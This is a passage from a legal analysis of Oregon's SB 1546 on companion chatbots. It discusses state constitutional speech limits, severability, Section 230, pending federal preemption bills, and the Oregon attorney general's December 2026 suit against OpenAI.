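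Oregon's break reminders are closer to a warning that use is harmful, which companies are more likely to contest. The trade group NetChoice is suing over New York's mental health labels for social media and compares them to a Colorado measure that a court blocked, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. States have also won, as in June 2026, when the federal appeals court that covers Ohio sided with the state on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute that ruling to a "moral panic". It doesn't bind any court in Oregon.

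Oregon's own constitution may be the greater threat to SB 1546. Article I, section 8, forbids laws restricting the right to speak "on any subject whatever", and under *State v. Robertson* (1982) a law aimed at the content of speech is invalid unless it fits a well-established historical exception. In *Moser v. Frohnmayer* (1993), the Oregon Supreme Court struck down a ban on automated sales calls under this provision. An operator could cite *Moser* against the rules for minors because the ban covered recorded messages delivered by machines. The state could answer that those rules target harm to children and require only "reasonable measures", but the operator would still have a serious argument.

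The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 1546, unlike the California and Washington laws, has no severability clause, which would keep the rest of the act in force if a court struck down part of it. The omission has limited effect because a general Oregon statute, ORS 174.040, already presumes that the legislature wants the remaining parts to survive, unless they are incomplete on their own or the legislature clearly wouldn't have passed them alone. For example, the suicide protocol would almost certainly survive if a court struck down the rule against simulated romance with minors. But no part of the act could survive without the definition of a companion, because every duty depends on it.

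### Section 230 and federal preemption

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects a website from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provided. The Nevada company would get little help from this law because its own system wrote the replies. Under the statute, a company responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as a provider of it.

The argument is stronger for a site that hosts characters written by its users, and stronger still for an app store, which could say that it only distributes other people's software. The reply is that SB 1546 mostly requires safety measures and doesn't treat anyone as the publisher of a message. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which allowed parents to sue over the design of a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. But the store didn't design the companion, so *Lemmon* helps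 less against the store than against the company that did.

Federal preemption means that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, there was no reported federal statute overriding state chatbot laws, although Congress had several proposals:

- GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft in the House that would suspend state laws "related to AI development". Oregon could say that it regulates the offering of a finished product. An operator could point to the word "designed" in the definition, but that describes which products the act covers, and the duties apply to whoever offers them.
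- A draft by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws more generally, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which could set national standards for companion chatbots and displace state ones, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).
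- Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a federal framework for children's use of chatbots, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes.

President Trump has also pressed states not to regulate AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating it anyway. MultiState adds that the administration asked Congress to leave state child safety laws alone. If Congress adopted that exception, it might save SB 1546's rules only for minors, because the suicide protocol and the general notice protect adults as well.

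### Lawsuits and proposed changes as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, weeks before SB 1546's duties begin, there were no reported suits under the law. There were also no reported rulings on what counts as a companion or an operator under the similar laws already in force in New York and California.

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, has sued OpenAI under a different law, the Unlawful Trade Practices Act. In his complaint of 17 November, he accuses the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children and seeks at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Oregon suit, but after the earlier ones it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

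Rayfield doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion, because his case is about what OpenAI told the public. He has no power to enforce SB 1546. The law also expressly preserves an operator's duties under other laws, so winning an argument about the definition of a companion wouldn't protect OpenAI from a suit like his.

Attorney General Rayfield's case against OpenAI could still help private plaintiffs later. Duncan (2026) writes in the state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, that ChatGPT is "designed to provide a human-like experience" that draws children into emotional dependence. This description is close to the design requirement in SB 1546. If the Multnomah County court made public any internal documents about how OpenAI shaped ChatGPT's personality, a plaintiff could use them to argue that the company designed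 ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. The plaintiff would still need to show that ChatGPT asked unprompted questions about emotional topics.

No proposal to change SB 1546's definitions was reported for the legislative session that starts in January 2027. The one AI proposal reported for that session concerns insurers and banks. *Oregon Proposes Expanding Scrutiny of How Insurance Companies and Banks Use AI* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Governor Kotek has asked for $1.4 million so that the state's financial regulator can look for harmful uses of AI in those industries.
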